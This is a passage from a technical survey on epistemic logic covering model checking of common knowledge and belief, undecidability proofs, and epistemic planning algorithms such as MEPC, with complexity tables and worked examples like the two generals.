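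The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions. If an agent has 20 Boolean variables, the diagram for its arrows needs only 60 questions when each variable of the first state comes right before its counterpart in the second, but more than a million when all the variables of the first state come before those of the second.

Lomuscio and Penczek apply the method to the *dining cryptographers*. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner. They want to find out which, without revealing who paid if it was one of them. Each neighbouring pair secretly flips a coin, and each cryptographer announces whether the two coins they can see match. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An even number of "different" announcements means that none of them paid. Model checking confirms that this then becomes common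 knowledge among them.

In 2015, Lomuscio and Penczek estimated that MCMAS could usefully check models with around 10^12 reachable states, depending on the example. They also describe *bounded model checking*, which looks for a short counterexample by translating the question into propositional logic. This is well suited to showing that common belief fails, because one finite path is enough. To confirm that C p is true, however, the search must cover paths long enough to reach every relevant state. They report that bounded model checking tends to work better for small formulas about very large models, and BDDs for complex formulas.

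These methods check one number of agents at a time, so a result for three cryptographers may not hold for four. For some classes of systems with identical agents, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio showed how to compute a *cutoff*, a number of agents beyond which the answer no longer changes. No method can do this for every system, because checking all numbers of agents at once is undecidable in general (no algorithm always gives the right answer).

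### Tools for knowledge and tools for belief

MCMAS draws an arrow for an agent between two states whenever the agent's local state is the same in both. MCK, another model checker, draws one whenever the agent's observations are the same. Such arrows always form equivalence relations, so the built-in operators of both tools express knowledge, not belief.

The loop that Lomuscio and Penczek give for C would also work for KD45 beliefs. It starts with the worlds where p is false and repeatedly replaces the current set with all worlds that have an arrow into it. For knowledge, the set never shrinks, because every world has an arrow to itself. In KD45, the set may lose worlds in the first round, as it does for the two diners, but it never shrinks after that, because each level of belief implies the lower ones. The loop therefore ends with exactly the worlds where C p is false.

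Without any conditions on the arrows, the loop may run forever. Suppose each of two worlds has an arrow to the other but not to itself, and p is false at one of them. The set then alternates between the two worlds. To avoid this, the program must keep a record of the worlds it has already rejected.

SMCDEL, Malvin Gattinger's model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, handles both knowledge and belief. In this logic, an action is a small model of what agents think may be happening. To encode knowledge, the user lists the variables each agent observes. To encode belief, the user supplies a formula that relates the variables of the current state to a second copy of them, which describes the states the agent considers possible. For the trusting sender, this formula would be "the bit and the acknowledgement have the same values as now, and the receiver has the bit".

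If a tool has only knowledge operators, users can define the trusting sender's belief in p as knowledge that if the bit has arrived, then p is true. But the tool's common knowledge operator C would still follow all the knowledge arrows, including those to worlds where the bit has not arrived. Common belief therefore needs its own fixed-point computation.

### What agents remember

In a running system, an agent's arrows also depend on what the agent remembers. *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* (Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden) compares three assumptions about memory.

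- *Current observation*: an agent relies only on what it observes now.
- *Observation and clock*: it also knows the time.
- *Perfect recall*: it relies on everything it has observed so far.

Suppose a light may flash once in a room where everybody would see it. If it flashes, agents with perfect recall have common knowledge of the flash from then on. Agents who rely only on their current observation lose this common knowledge as soon as the light goes out. Engelhardt and colleagues consider perfect recall the best assumption for analysing security, because an attacker may remember everything, but the other two assumptions are closer to how engineers build systems.

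If agents rely only on their current observation, how the system reached its present state does not matter, so the worlds are just the reachable states and the reachability algorithm applies directly. With perfect recall, two histories that end in the same state can leave an agent with different knowledge. Each history must then be a separate world, and even a finite program can have infinitely many histories.

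Van der Meyden shows this in *Dynamics of Common Knowledge* with the earlier example of a message that arrives either at once or after one second. The system has three states: unsent, on its way, and arrived. The sender sees only whether the message has left, and the receiver sees only whether it has arrived.

If the sender relies on its current observation, it never knows that the message has arrived, because "on its way" and "arrived" look the same to it. With perfect recall, it knows of the arrival a second after sending. But there are 19 possible histories of ten observations, and the agents' arrows connect them in a row. The message has not arrived in the last two histories in the row. At the other end, where the message left and arrived as early as possible, levels 1 to 16 of "the message has arrived" hold and level 17 fails. Longer histories form longer rows, so the message's arrival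 never becomes common knowledge.

An algorithm can check individual knowledge without storing whole histories. To determine what Ann knows, it only has to update the set of states she considers possible each time she observes something. To determine what she knows about Bob's knowledge, it must also track the sets he might have in each of those states. Shilov and Garanina show that with three states and two agents, there are at most 3 × 2^3 × 2^3 = 192 descriptions of the current state and what each agent considers possible. One more level of knowledge about knowledge raises the bound to 3 × 2^192 × 2^192, or about 10^116.

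*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) determines exactly how much memory these extra levels require. The *alternation depth* of a formula is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another, counting consecutive operators for the same agent as one. "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows p" has alternation depth 3. With perfect recall, checking formulas of depth 1 takes polynomial memory, checking those of depth 2 takes exponential memory, and each further level adds another exponential. The problem is therefore *nonelementary*, meaning that no fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas.

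| What agents use | Branching time, with C | Linear time, with C | Either kind of time, without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | same as with C |
| Observation and clock | within PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | same as with C |
| Perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable | decidable but nonelementary |

In linear time, formulas describe a single run, and in branching time, each temporal operator refers to all possible futures or to some of them. Model checking for linear time is already PSPACE-complete without any knowledge operators, so adding C does not raise the complexity class in the first two rows. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that knowledge operators can still make large models harder to check. Without these operators, the time needed for a fixed formula grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and the formulas that engineers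 check are usually short. With them, the problem can remain hard even for a fixed formula.

### How histories can encode a computation

C adds no computational difficulty when agents have no memory, but with perfect recall it can make the problem undecidable. Van der Meyden and Shilov proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable for two or more agents with perfect recall when the language contains both C and "until". The formula "q until r" means that r is true now or later, and q is true at every moment before then. Shilov and Garanina, who extend this work to branching time, report that the problem is PSPACE-complete with C but without "until".

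The paper's own proof encodes a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells, a finite set of internal states, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Each history represents the contents of the tape, with one moment for each cell, in order. With perfect recall, an agent confuses two histories only if they look the same to it at every moment, so the proof can use the agents' arrows to compare two tapes cell by cell.

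Two agents are enough to encode one step of a computation. In the example below, the machine reads the symbol R in state q1, writes 1, moves right and enters state q2. The table shows three neighbouring cells in three histories.

| History | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | R, head in state q1 | blank | blank |
| In between | R, head about to leave state q1 | blank, head about to arrive in state q2 | blank |
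| After the step | 1 | blank, head in state q2 | blank |

One agent sees only the old symbols and the head's old position and state, so it cannot tell "before" from "in between". The other sees only the new symbols and the head's new position and state, so it cannot tell "in between" from "after". An arrow of the first agent followed by an arrow of the second therefore leads from one tape to the next. The system's rules allow only "in between" histories in which neighbouring cells fit together, so the arrows cannot produce a step the machine would not take.

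A path of arrows from the starting tape now traces a whole computation. It reaches a halted tape exactly when the machine halts within the available cells. So the agents have common knowledge that the tape has not halted exactly when the machine does not halt in that space. (The arrows also lead back to earlier tapes, but this makes no difference. Each tape has only one successor, so every tape connected to a halted one leads to it.)

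The length of the history limits the number of cells, so the tape gains blank cells as time passes. The formula "at some future time, it will not be common knowledge that the machine has not halted" is true exactly when the machine eventually halts. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so none can decide whether such formulas are true. "At some future time" is a special case of "until". Without "until", a formula can refer only to a fixed number of steps ahead, which limits the tape and explains why polynomial memory is enough.

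The same result holds for common belief, because the arrows in the proof form equivalence relations, which satisfy all the conditions of KD45. It also holds without the symbol C if the language has general fixed points, since these can define C. In *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013) keep the problem decidable by restricting fixed points so that they cannot express any form of common knowledge.

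Probability can also make model checking undecidable. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) shows this for agents that have perfect recall and know how much time has passed (synchronous perfect recall). For these agents, checking formulas about probability becomes undecidable once temporal operators can reach any distance into the future.

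### Asking about all systems

We can also ask whether a formula about knowledge and time is true in some system or in every system. In the 1980s, Halpern and Vardi classified 96 logics by features such as whether agents remember, whether they share a clock, and whether the language contains C. In 1989 they found that when agents have perfect recall and the language contains C, deciding whether a formula is true in every system is Π^1_1-complete, which makes it harder than the halting problem. No program can list all the formulas that are true in every system, so no proof system can prove exactly those formulas.

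By contrast, the system with the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule is complete when the language has no time operators. The effect of adding time also depends on whether agents have memory. Shilov and Garanina report that for agents without memory, satisfiability for branching time with C is EXPTIME-complete, as it is without time.

*Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* gives proof systems for many of the logics that can have one. It also notes that perfect recall generally requires an unlimited number of local states, because an agent needs a separate state for each history it can tell apart. If agents have no clock, the paper's definition ignores repetitions, so an agent that sees "red, red, green" has the same history as one that sees "red, green".

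For branching time without C, published results conflict on whether satisfiability with perfect recall is decidable. Shilov and Garanina list it as decidable but nonelementary, citing Halpern and Vardi. *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) proves that it is undecidable, although checking a given system is decidable.

### Ways to keep the problem decidable

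One remedy is to limit how far ahead a formula looks. Van der Meyden's *Model Checking Knowledge and Time* describes how MCK checks what an agent with perfect recall knows after exactly k steps. MCK gives the agent's observation at each step its own variables and represents all histories of that length in one BDD. With ten observation variables and 20 steps, the observations alone require about 200 variables. The version described there supported C only for agents who rely on their current observation. Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic* later presented BDD algorithms for parts of a language with C under all these assumptions about memory.

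Another remedy is to limit each agent to a fixed amount of memory, which we can then include in the state of the system and treat as something the agent observes. Checking can still take a lot of computation, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and also with n if agents remember the last n states.

Some systems are decidable even with perfect recall and C:

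- *Broadcast.* If agents communicate only by messages that everyone receives at the same time, Engelhardt and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough.
- *No learning.* Polynomial memory is also enough if agents have a clock and never rule out a possibility as time passes. If they have no clock, *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* leaves it open whether the problem is decidable.
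- *Hierarchical observation.* Suppose Ann observes everything that Bob observes, and perhaps more. Bob then has an arrow wherever Ann has one, so combining their arrows gives Bob's relation, which is already transitive. Whatever Bob knows is therefore common knowledge between them. We can replace C with Bob's knowledge operator and use the algorithms for languages without C.

The argument about hierarchical observation does not carry over to belief. An agent that observes more than another may still make different assumptions about what it cannot observe, so its arrows may lead to worlds that the other agent does not consider possible.

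*Public actions*, which everybody observes, can change the facts and rule out worlds, but they never create new uncertainty, so the number of worlds does not grow. With finitely many basic facts, a finite starting model can lead to only finitely many different models, and we can evaluate C in each of them. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) proves that with public actions, deciding whether a team has a strategy for reaching a goal about individual knowledge is EXPTIME-complete.

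Restricting the formula can also make checking much faster. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, consider formulas about knowledge and the past. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the system for positive formulas, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested, and at most exponential time for negative ones.

Recent work continues to find decidable cases without the C operator. In *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete*, Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber (2025) study agents who learn by comparing public observations with the patterns they expect. In their example, a drone works out which side of a border it is on from the order in which it sees different kinds of trees. Deciding satisfiability for this logic takes doubly exponential time in general.

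*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* proves that model checking is decidable for formulas without C about what agents know of one another's strategies. Checking such a formula requires information only up to its depth of nested knowledge. When formulas can contain C, agents may have common knowledge of some strategies, which no finite depth captures. One possible approach is to store a finite description of what agents know individually, together with a list of the agents whose strategies are common knowledge, but it remains open whether this would make the problem decidable.

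## Why can a planner search forever for common belief?

A model checker checks whether the agents in a given system reach a common belief. A planner has a harder task because it must find actions that produce one. *Epistemic planning* is the search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal about what agents know or believe. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who wants to collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it without her finding out. If she is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office.

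In dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a planning task consists of:

- an *initial state*, which is a finite Kripke model with one world marked as the actual one;
- a finite set of *actions*;
- a *goal*, which is a formula about the facts and about what agents know or believe.

A solution is a finite sequence of actions that makes the goal true at the actual world. Each action must be possible when its turn comes.

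### Multiplying a model by an action

DEL describes an action by an *event model*, which is like a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. One event is the actual one. Each event has a *precondition*, a formula that must be true for the event to happen, and may have *postconditions*, which specify the facts it changes. An arrow for agent i from event e to event f means that when e happens, i considers it possible that f is happening.

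To carry out an action, we multiply the current model by the event model. This is called the *product update*.

1. Pair each world w with each event e whose precondition is true at w. These pairs are the new worlds.
2. Draw an arrow for agent i from (w, e) to (v, f) if i has an arrow from w to v and an arrow from e to f.
3. Give (w, e) the same facts as w, apart from those that e changes.
4. Pair the old actual world with the actual event to get the new actual world.

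*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the two generals, Ann and Bob, who can communicate only by messenger. Let d be "Ann will attack at dawn". The initial state has two worlds, w1 and w2, and the messenger is with Ann in both. In w1, the actual world, d is true, and in w2 it is false. Ann knows what she has decided, but Bob cannot tell w1 from w2.

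The action "Ann sends the messenger" has two events. In e1, the actual event, the messenger reaches Bob. Its precondition is that d is true and the messenger is with Ann. In e2, which can always happen, the enemy captures him. Ann cannot tell e1 from e2, but Bob can. Every world and every event also has a loop for each general.

Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but (w2, e1) drops out because d is false at w2. Three worlds remain.

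| New world | d | Messenger | Other worlds Ann considers possible | Other worlds Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w1, e1), actual | true | with Bob | (w1, e2) | none |
| (w1, e2) | true | captured | (w1, e1) | (w2, e2) |
| (w2, e2) | false | captured | none | (w1, e2) |

Ann's arrows link the first two worlds because she cannot tell the two events apart. Bob's arrows link the last two because he cannot tell w1 from w2 when no messenger arrives. The three worlds form a row, like those in the e-mail model. Bob now knows that Ann will attack, but she does not know that he knows.

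### A search with no end

In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) give a planner these two worlds, the goal C d, and two actions: Ann sends the messenger to Bob, or Bob sends him back to Ann. In both actions, the actual event is the messenger's safe arrival.

After the first message, only Bob can send the messenger. His action also has two events, so there are six pairs of a world and an event. Safe arrival requires the messenger to be with Bob, which is true only at the actual world, so four pairs remain. In the same way, each later message adds one world to the row. After k messages, the row has k + 2 worlds, and d is false only at the far end. Level k of d therefore holds at the actual world, but level k + 1 does not.

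Suppose the planner tries plans in order of length. It computes the state after one message, finds that C d is false, and goes on to the state after two. Some action is always possible and leads to a new state, so the planner never runs out of states, and it never reaches the goal. We can prove by induction that the task has no solution, but at any point the planner has examined only finitely many states.

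A planner that reasons only about m Boolean facts and remembers the states it has visited must eventually stop, because there are at most 2^m states. The number of states is still finite if a single agent with S5 knowledge is uncertain about the facts. With two agents, there can be infinitely many states, because each agent can be uncertain about the other's uncertainty, and so on to any depth.

The search does stop if the goal is a fixed level of belief instead of C d, since n messages are enough for level n. It also stops if Ann assumes her messenger will arrive, so that her arrows from both events lead only to e1, because a single message then creates common belief, as before.

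### Undecidable even without C

The generals' search is endless because no finite number of messages can achieve C d. Planning also has a difficulty that does not depend on C. The *plan existence problem* is to decide whether a given task has a solution. If it has one, a planner that tries every sequence of actions in order of length will find it. But no algorithm can correctly identify all the tasks that have no solution.

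Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, proved this for two agents with S5 knowledge, using a language without C and actions that never change facts. Their proof encodes a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer that can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether they halt.

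Each state in the proof contains three chains of worlds, whose lengths record the current instruction and the values of the two counters. An action can lengthen a chain by copying one of its worlds twice, or shorten it by leaving out the last world. The goal is for the first chain to have the length that stands for "halt", so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts.

In *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning*, Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2018) showed that planning is undecidable even with two agents, six propositions, a fixed goal and a single fixed action. Only the initial state varies, and the planner chooses only how many times to repeat the action.

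The proof uses a *cellular automaton*, a line of cells that all change their symbols at the same time. Each cell's new symbol depends on its own symbol and those of its two neighbours. In the planning task, a row of worlds represents the line of cells. Five propositions encode the automaton's 18 symbols, and the sixth is true at every other world, which makes it possible to tell left from right. The action updates all the symbols and adds two blank worlds at each end of the row.

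The computation ends when a certain pattern appears anywhere in the row. The goal, written with C, is that the pattern's absence is not common knowledge. Adding two actions makes C unnecessary. One shifts every symbol one cell to the left, and the other shifts every symbol one cell to the right. A plan can then finish by moving the pattern to the actual world, where a formula without C can detect it. The extra actions do not create false solutions, because shifting and then computing gives the same result as computing and then shifting.

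### What the preconditions may contain

Researchers have tried to find easier classes of tasks by limiting the modal depth of the preconditions. A precondition of depth 0 is about facts only, such as "the messenger is with Ann". At depth 1 it may also mention what an agent knows about the facts, and at depth 2 it may mention what an agent knows about another's knowledge. The table gives the results for tasks with two or more agents and no C in the goal. When actions change facts, their postconditions have depth 0.

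| Depth of preconditions | Actions never change facts | Actions may change facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | decidable, PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| at most 1 | undecidable | undecidable |
| at most 2 | undecidable | undecidable |

(One table by Burigana and colleagues lists depth 1 with changing facts as decidable, but their own introduction gives the opposite result.)

At depth 0 without changes of fact, the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists also depends on the shape of the event models. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, found that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the events form trees, and only NP-complete when they form chains or there is a single event.

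If depth-0 actions can change facts, the states may grow forever, as they do for the generals. Plan existence is still decidable, because the growth follows a regular pattern that a finite automaton can describe. According to Bolander, the known algorithm takes (n + 1)-fold exponential time for a goal of modal depth n. Maubert and colleagues report that the decidability result extends from single plans to infinite trees of actions, with goals about how knowledge develops over time.

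These algorithms do not extend to all goals that contain C. The Turing machine encoding from the model-checking proof also works here, with a single action whose conditions have depth 0. Each world represents a tape. The action has one event for each kind of cell, and repeating it makes every tape longer. The goal "it is not common knowledge that the machine has not halted" is then achievable exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can therefore decide every task of this kind, although a short induction settles the generals' task.

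For a single agent, whether plan existence is decidable depends on negative introspection (principle 5). Aucher and Bolander show that it is decidable for an agent who satisfies principles 4 and 5, because every formula about such an agent is equivalent to one of depth 1. Without principle 5, the problem can be undecidable even for one agent.

### Matching dominoes

Depth 1 without changes of fact was the last open case in the table, and Bolander had listed it as an open question. Achilleos settled it in April 2026 in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*.

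The proof uses *Post's Correspondence Problem*, a puzzle about dominoes with a string of 0s and 1s on each half. The task is to decide whether we can lay some of the dominoes side by side, using each as often as we like, so that the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves. For example, suppose domino A has 1 on top and 10 below, and domino B has 01 on top and 1 below. Placing A before B gives 101 in both rows. No algorithm can solve this puzzle for every set of dominoes.

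Achilleos turns any set of dominoes into a planning task whose plans have two stages. The state has two branches of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom string.

1. In the first stage, each action adds a domino by lengthening both branches. One further action ends this stage for good.
2. In the second stage, each action removes a 0 or a 1 from the end of both branches. If either branch doesn't end in that symbol, the action leaves a permanent mark of failure.

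The planner's goal is to empty both branches with no mark of failure, after adding at least one domino. For dominoes A and B, the solution is to add A, add B, end the first stage, and then remove 1, 0 and 1.

The actions cannot change facts, so they cannot write new symbols. Each branch therefore ends in a few worlds already labelled 0 and 1. An action copies the symbols it needs from these worlds and keeps the worlds for later use. The preconditions only have to detect the end of a branch, and an auxiliary world one arrow away is enough to mark it. To make the proof work for two agents with S5 knowledge, Achilleos alternates the agents' arrows along each branch and puts separators between the symbols.

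This proof also uses a language without C. It shows that planning can be undecidable even if no action depends on what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

### When an update leaves an agent with no possible world

Planning for belief raises a further problem, because an update can destroy the consistency of an agent's beliefs.

Suppose Ann and Bob do not know whether the dinner is on, and a friend privately tells Ann that it is. In the event model, Ann's only arrow from the actual event is a loop, but Bob's leads to an event where nothing happens. After the update, Bob wrongly believes that Ann is still uncertain. Such private announcements are useful in planning, and Aucher and Bolander use one to each person to reach the goal that both know a piece of news but neither knows that the other does.

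But suppose Bob has heard nothing yet, and Ann announces to him that she knows the dinner is on. This action has a single event, whose precondition is that Ann believes the dinner is on. This is true at the actual world but false at every world Bob considers possible. The update removes those worlds, so Bob has no arrows left and believes everything, including contradictions.

Bob's relation is no longer serial, so principle D fails. Principles 4 and 5 still hold if the event model also satisfies them, because they only require further arrows between worlds that are still in the model, whereas D requires some possible world to remain.

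A truthful public announcement can produce common belief in anything if everyone in the group had ruled out what it says. Suppose the dinner is on, but Ann and Bob both believe that it is off and consider only one world possible. Publicly announcing that the dinner is on removes that world. No world is then reachable, so C q is true for every q. A planner could use such an announcement to "achieve" common belief in any proposition.

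Burigana and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such updates:

- *Revise the beliefs.* When news contradicts what an agent believes, the agent gets new possible worlds that fit the news.
- *Restrict the states and actions.* Suitable conditions on both can guarantee that KD45 survives every update.
- *Reject the action.* A plan counts as a solution only if every state along the way satisfies the chosen axioms.

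Rejection is the simplest to implement, but it rules out any plan that tells people something they were sure was false, even when they need to hear it.

### If knowledge commutes

Burigana and colleagues look for an easier class of tasks by restricting what agents know about one another, instead of restricting the preconditions. Their approach is for S5 knowledge. If K_i p means that agent i knows p, their *commutativity axiom* is:

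K_i K_j p implies K_j K_i p.

If Ann knows that Bob knows something, then Bob also knows that Ann knows it. This means that any world we can reach by following one of Ann's arrows and then one of Bob's must also be reachable by following one of Bob's and then one of Ann's.

The axiom holds, for example, if two coins lie on a table and everyone knows that Ann sees only the first and Bob only the second. Ann's step can change the second coin and Bob's step can change the first, so the order of the steps makes no difference. The axiom fails in the e-mail model because Ann's step followed by Bob's can lead from r to n, but Bob's step followed by Ann's can lead only to r or u.

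With this axiom, a single nested formula can replace C. For a group of Ann, Bob and Carol, C p is equivalent to K_Ann K_Bob K_Carol p. C p implies the nested formula. For the converse, the nested formula must also imply every longer chain, such as K_Bob K_Ann K_Bob K_Carol p.

1. By commutativity, we can reorder the operators to get K_Ann K_Bob K_Bob K_Carol p.
2. In S5, K_Bob K_Bob p is equivalent to K_Bob p, so we can merge the repeated operators. This gives K_Ann K_Bob K_Carol p.
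3. If a chain leaves somebody out, it still follows from the full nesting, because whatever someone knows is true. For example, K_Ann K_Bob K_Carol p implies K_Ann K_Carol p.

Every chain therefore follows from the one formula, so every level holds. With n agents, each reachable world is at most n arrows away.

Burigana and colleagues conclude that planning becomes decidable. They first merge worlds that satisfy the same formulas. They then argue that, because all paths are short, the number of agents and basic facts limits how many worlds a state can have. If so, there are only finitely many states, and a planner that records the states it has visited must eventually stop.

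However, this argument has a gap. Short paths limit how far away the worlds are, but not how many there are. Suppose Ann and Bob each draw a number from 1 to N, possibly the same one, and see only their own. Let the only basic fact be p, "Ann's number is not higher than Bob's". One step of each agent, in either order, can lead from any world to any other, so the axiom holds. But formulas can tell all N^2 worlds apart:

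- Bob knows p exactly when he has N.
- Ann knows "if p is true, Bob knows it" exactly when she has N.
- Bob knows "if p is false, Ann has N" exactly when he has N or N − 1.

Continuing in this way, we can identify every number with a formula about p. N can be as large as we like, so having only two agents and one fact does not limit the size of a state. The reduction of C to one nested formula is correct, but the claim that planning is decidable needs a different proof.

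### What the axiom rules out

In the generals' task, the axiom does end the search, because it rules out the state after the first message. In that state, Bob knows that Ann knows d, but Ann does not know that Bob knows it. The planner rejects the message, has no other action to try, and returns "no".

The answer is correct, but it does not show that messages cannot create common knowledge, because the planner would also return "no" if the gowere only that Bob should know d, which a single message achieves. The axiom excludes the generals' uncertainty about each other, so we cannot use it to determine what they could do despite that uncertainty.

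Burigana and colleagues recommend the axiom for agents who cooperate closely and can observe one another's actions. They show that two existing planning systems fit the axiom when restricted to knowledge and to actions that everyone notices, even if some agents do not see the result. The generals' messages are not actions of this kind, because Bob does not notice when the enemy captures a messenger.

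There are also two weaker versions of the axiom. In *b-commutativity*, the order may be reversed only for b repetitions of a pair of operators. For b = 2, the axiom is:

K_i K_j K_i K_j p implies K_j K_i K_j K_i p.

This allows the generals to exchange two messages before the planner rejects the third. In general, they can exchange 2b − 2 messages. A planner can then find the one-message plan for informing Bob, but the choice of b limits how many levels the generals can reach. With two agents, C p is equivalent to b repetitions of K_Ann K_Bob in front of p. Burigana and colleagues adapt the construction with two-counter machines to prove that plan existence is undecidable with three or more agents and b of at least 2.

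*Weak commutativity* allows reordering only in chains of a fixed number of different agents. For example, it may let us reorder K_Ann K_Bob K_Carol p but not K_Ann K_Bob p. Burigana and colleagues report that planning is decidable with weak commutativity for any number of agents, and with b-commutativity for two agents. Both proofs have the same gap because they rely on the same bound on the size of states.

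None of these results applies directly to belief. Ann can believe that Bob believes the dinner is on while she believes it is off, so B_Ann B_Bob p does not imply B_Ann p. Reordering and merging still work for KD45 agents whose beliefs commute. For two such agents, C p is equivalent to the conjunction of B_Ann p, B_Bob p and B_Ann B_Bob p. For a larger group, the conjunction contains one nested formula for every non-empty subset of its members.

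## How can a planner store common belief as a finite object?

No algorithm can solve every epistemic planning task, but researchers have built planners that solve many of them. A planner that works with common belief must store a finite object that determines what agents believe at infinitely many levels. It must also be able to check C p on that object and update the object after each action. Existing systems use very different objects, and the choice of object determines which beliefs a system can express.

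### Beliefs as ordinary variables

A classical planner handles only facts, which it stores as Boolean variables. In work published in 2015 and 2022, Christian Muise and colleagues made such planners usable for beliefs by translating each belief into its own variable. For example, "Ann believes that Bob believes the dinner is on" becomes one variable, which an action can set to true or false. To check that belief, the planner only has to read the variable.

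The modeller must fix a maximum depth before the translation. With five agents, there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 chains of one to four belief operators, and each chain needs its own variables for every fact. C p has no finite depth, so the translation cannot express it. For the two generals, a translation of depth 3 can express the goal that level 3 of "Ann will attack" holds, which three messages achieve, but it cannot express the levels above 3 that would still be missing.

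Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) point out in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* that the 2015 version is also restricted to storing beliefs about single facts and their negations. It therefore cannot express that Ann believes the dinner is on Friday or Saturday, unless she believes one of the two in particular.

Le, Fabiano and colleagues measured how depth affects running time in *EFP and PG-EFP*. In their Grapevine tasks, agents in two rooms share secrets, and the goals concern who has learned what. The table gives the running times for five agents and plans of two actions. RP-MEP is the 2015 version of Muise's planner. Le and colleagues' own planner, EFP, stores a Kripke model and needs no depth limit.

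| Depth of nested belief | RP-MEP | EFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 s | 0.91 s |
| 2 | 1.97 s | 0.91 s |
| 3 | 26.1 s | 0.97 s |
| 4 | 1,499 s | 0.95 s |
| 5 | over 25 minutes | 0.98 s |

### Beliefs as one formula

Huang and colleagues' own planner, MEPK, stores a single formula that describes the facts and everybody's beliefs. The formula is written in a form that represents each agent's beliefs as a list of the cases the agent considers possible. Ann's cases may contain a list for Bob, but not directly another list for Ann, because in KD45 her beliefs about her own beliefs add nothing. This form lets the program test the formula for consistency by testing each case separately, but converting a formula to it can make the formula exponentially longer.

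MEPK represents common belief as a *constraint*, a formula about facts alone, such as "each box is in exactly one room". The program makes the constraint common belief by applying it to every case at every depth. No action can change the constraint, however. If Ann tells Bob where a box is, they should come to commonly believe what she said, but MEPK can only add a few nested beliefs, such as that Ann believes that Bob now believes it.

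Liu and Liu, in *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Common Knowledge*, removed this restriction in 2018 with a planner called MEPC. Despite the title, its models satisfy KD45 and its operator C starts at level 1, so it deals with common belief. It stores a formula too, but one that uses a new operator for each agent:

C_a p is true at w exactly when p is true at the end of every path from w whose last arrow belongs to an agent other than a.

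In KD45, we can replace C p with formulas that use only these operators and individual belief. For Ann and Bob, C p is equivalent to the conjunction of B_Ann p, B_Bob p, C_Ann B_Ann p and C_Bob B_Bob p. C p implies all four. The proof of the converse starts with any reachable world v and a shortest path to it.

1. If the path has one arrow, p is true at v because Ann and Bob both believe p.
2. If it is longer, its last two arrows belong to different agents. Otherwise transitivity would provide a single arrow in place of the two, and the path would not be the shortest.
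3. Suppose the last arrow is Ann's and leads from u to v. The arrow into u is Bob's, so C_Ann B_Ann p guarantees that Ann believes p at u. So p is true at v. The same argument works with the names exchanged.

To test whether a formula is satisfiable, MEPC first builds a model without the KD45 conditions and then adds the missing arrows. The new operators matter because the added arrows could make the formula false. Suppose the formula requires a reachable world where Ann believes p. The program might draw one of Ann's arrows from w to u and another from u to v, with p true only at v. Ann then believes p at u. But the Euclidean condition requires a loop for Ann at u, where p is false, and once the loop is added she no longer believes p there. With the new operators, the formula specifies whose arrow leads to u. If it is Bob's, Ann needs no loop at u and still believes p there.

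The program must also detect when it keeps postponing a requirement. Suppose a formula says that p is common belief but that some reachable world makes p false. At each new world, the program can postpone making p false until a later world. It soon repeats an earlier combination of requirements. Since no world in this loop makes p false, the program rejects the formula.

### How MEPC changes its formula

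MEPC treats learning about a situation differently from changing it. Suppose Ann believes that the lamp and the heater are either both on or both off. If she sees that the lamp is on, she can conclude that the heater is on too. MEPC handles this with *revision*, which keeps only the old possibilities that fit the new information, if there are any. If she switches the lamp on herself, she learns nothing about the heater. MEPC handles this with *update*, which changes each old possibility separately.

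Nested beliefs make both operations harder. Suppose Ann believes that the dinner is off and also believes that she believes this. She and Bob then come to commonly believe that it is on. If the program changed only her outer belief, she would believe that the dinner is on while still believing that she believes it is off. MEPC therefore computes the new common beliefs first, applies them to the individual beliefs at every depth, and then adjusts what each agent considers possible.

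If the stored formula and the news are each consistent, the result is consistent too, so MEPC avoids the problem with the product update, where a surprising announcement can leave an agent with no possible world.

Liu and Liu tested MEPC on five kinds of task. The table shows some of the larger instances.

| Task | Total time | Time spent on satisfiability | States searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement to 5 agents about a missing book | 0.027 s | 0.008 s | 25 |
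| 5 muddy children | 108.7 s | 20.2 s | 6 |
| 4 agents, one of whom must not learn a secret is false | 738.6 s | 61.6 s | 70,951 |
| 2 agents locating 3 boxes | 1,953 s | 1,703 s | 35,351 |

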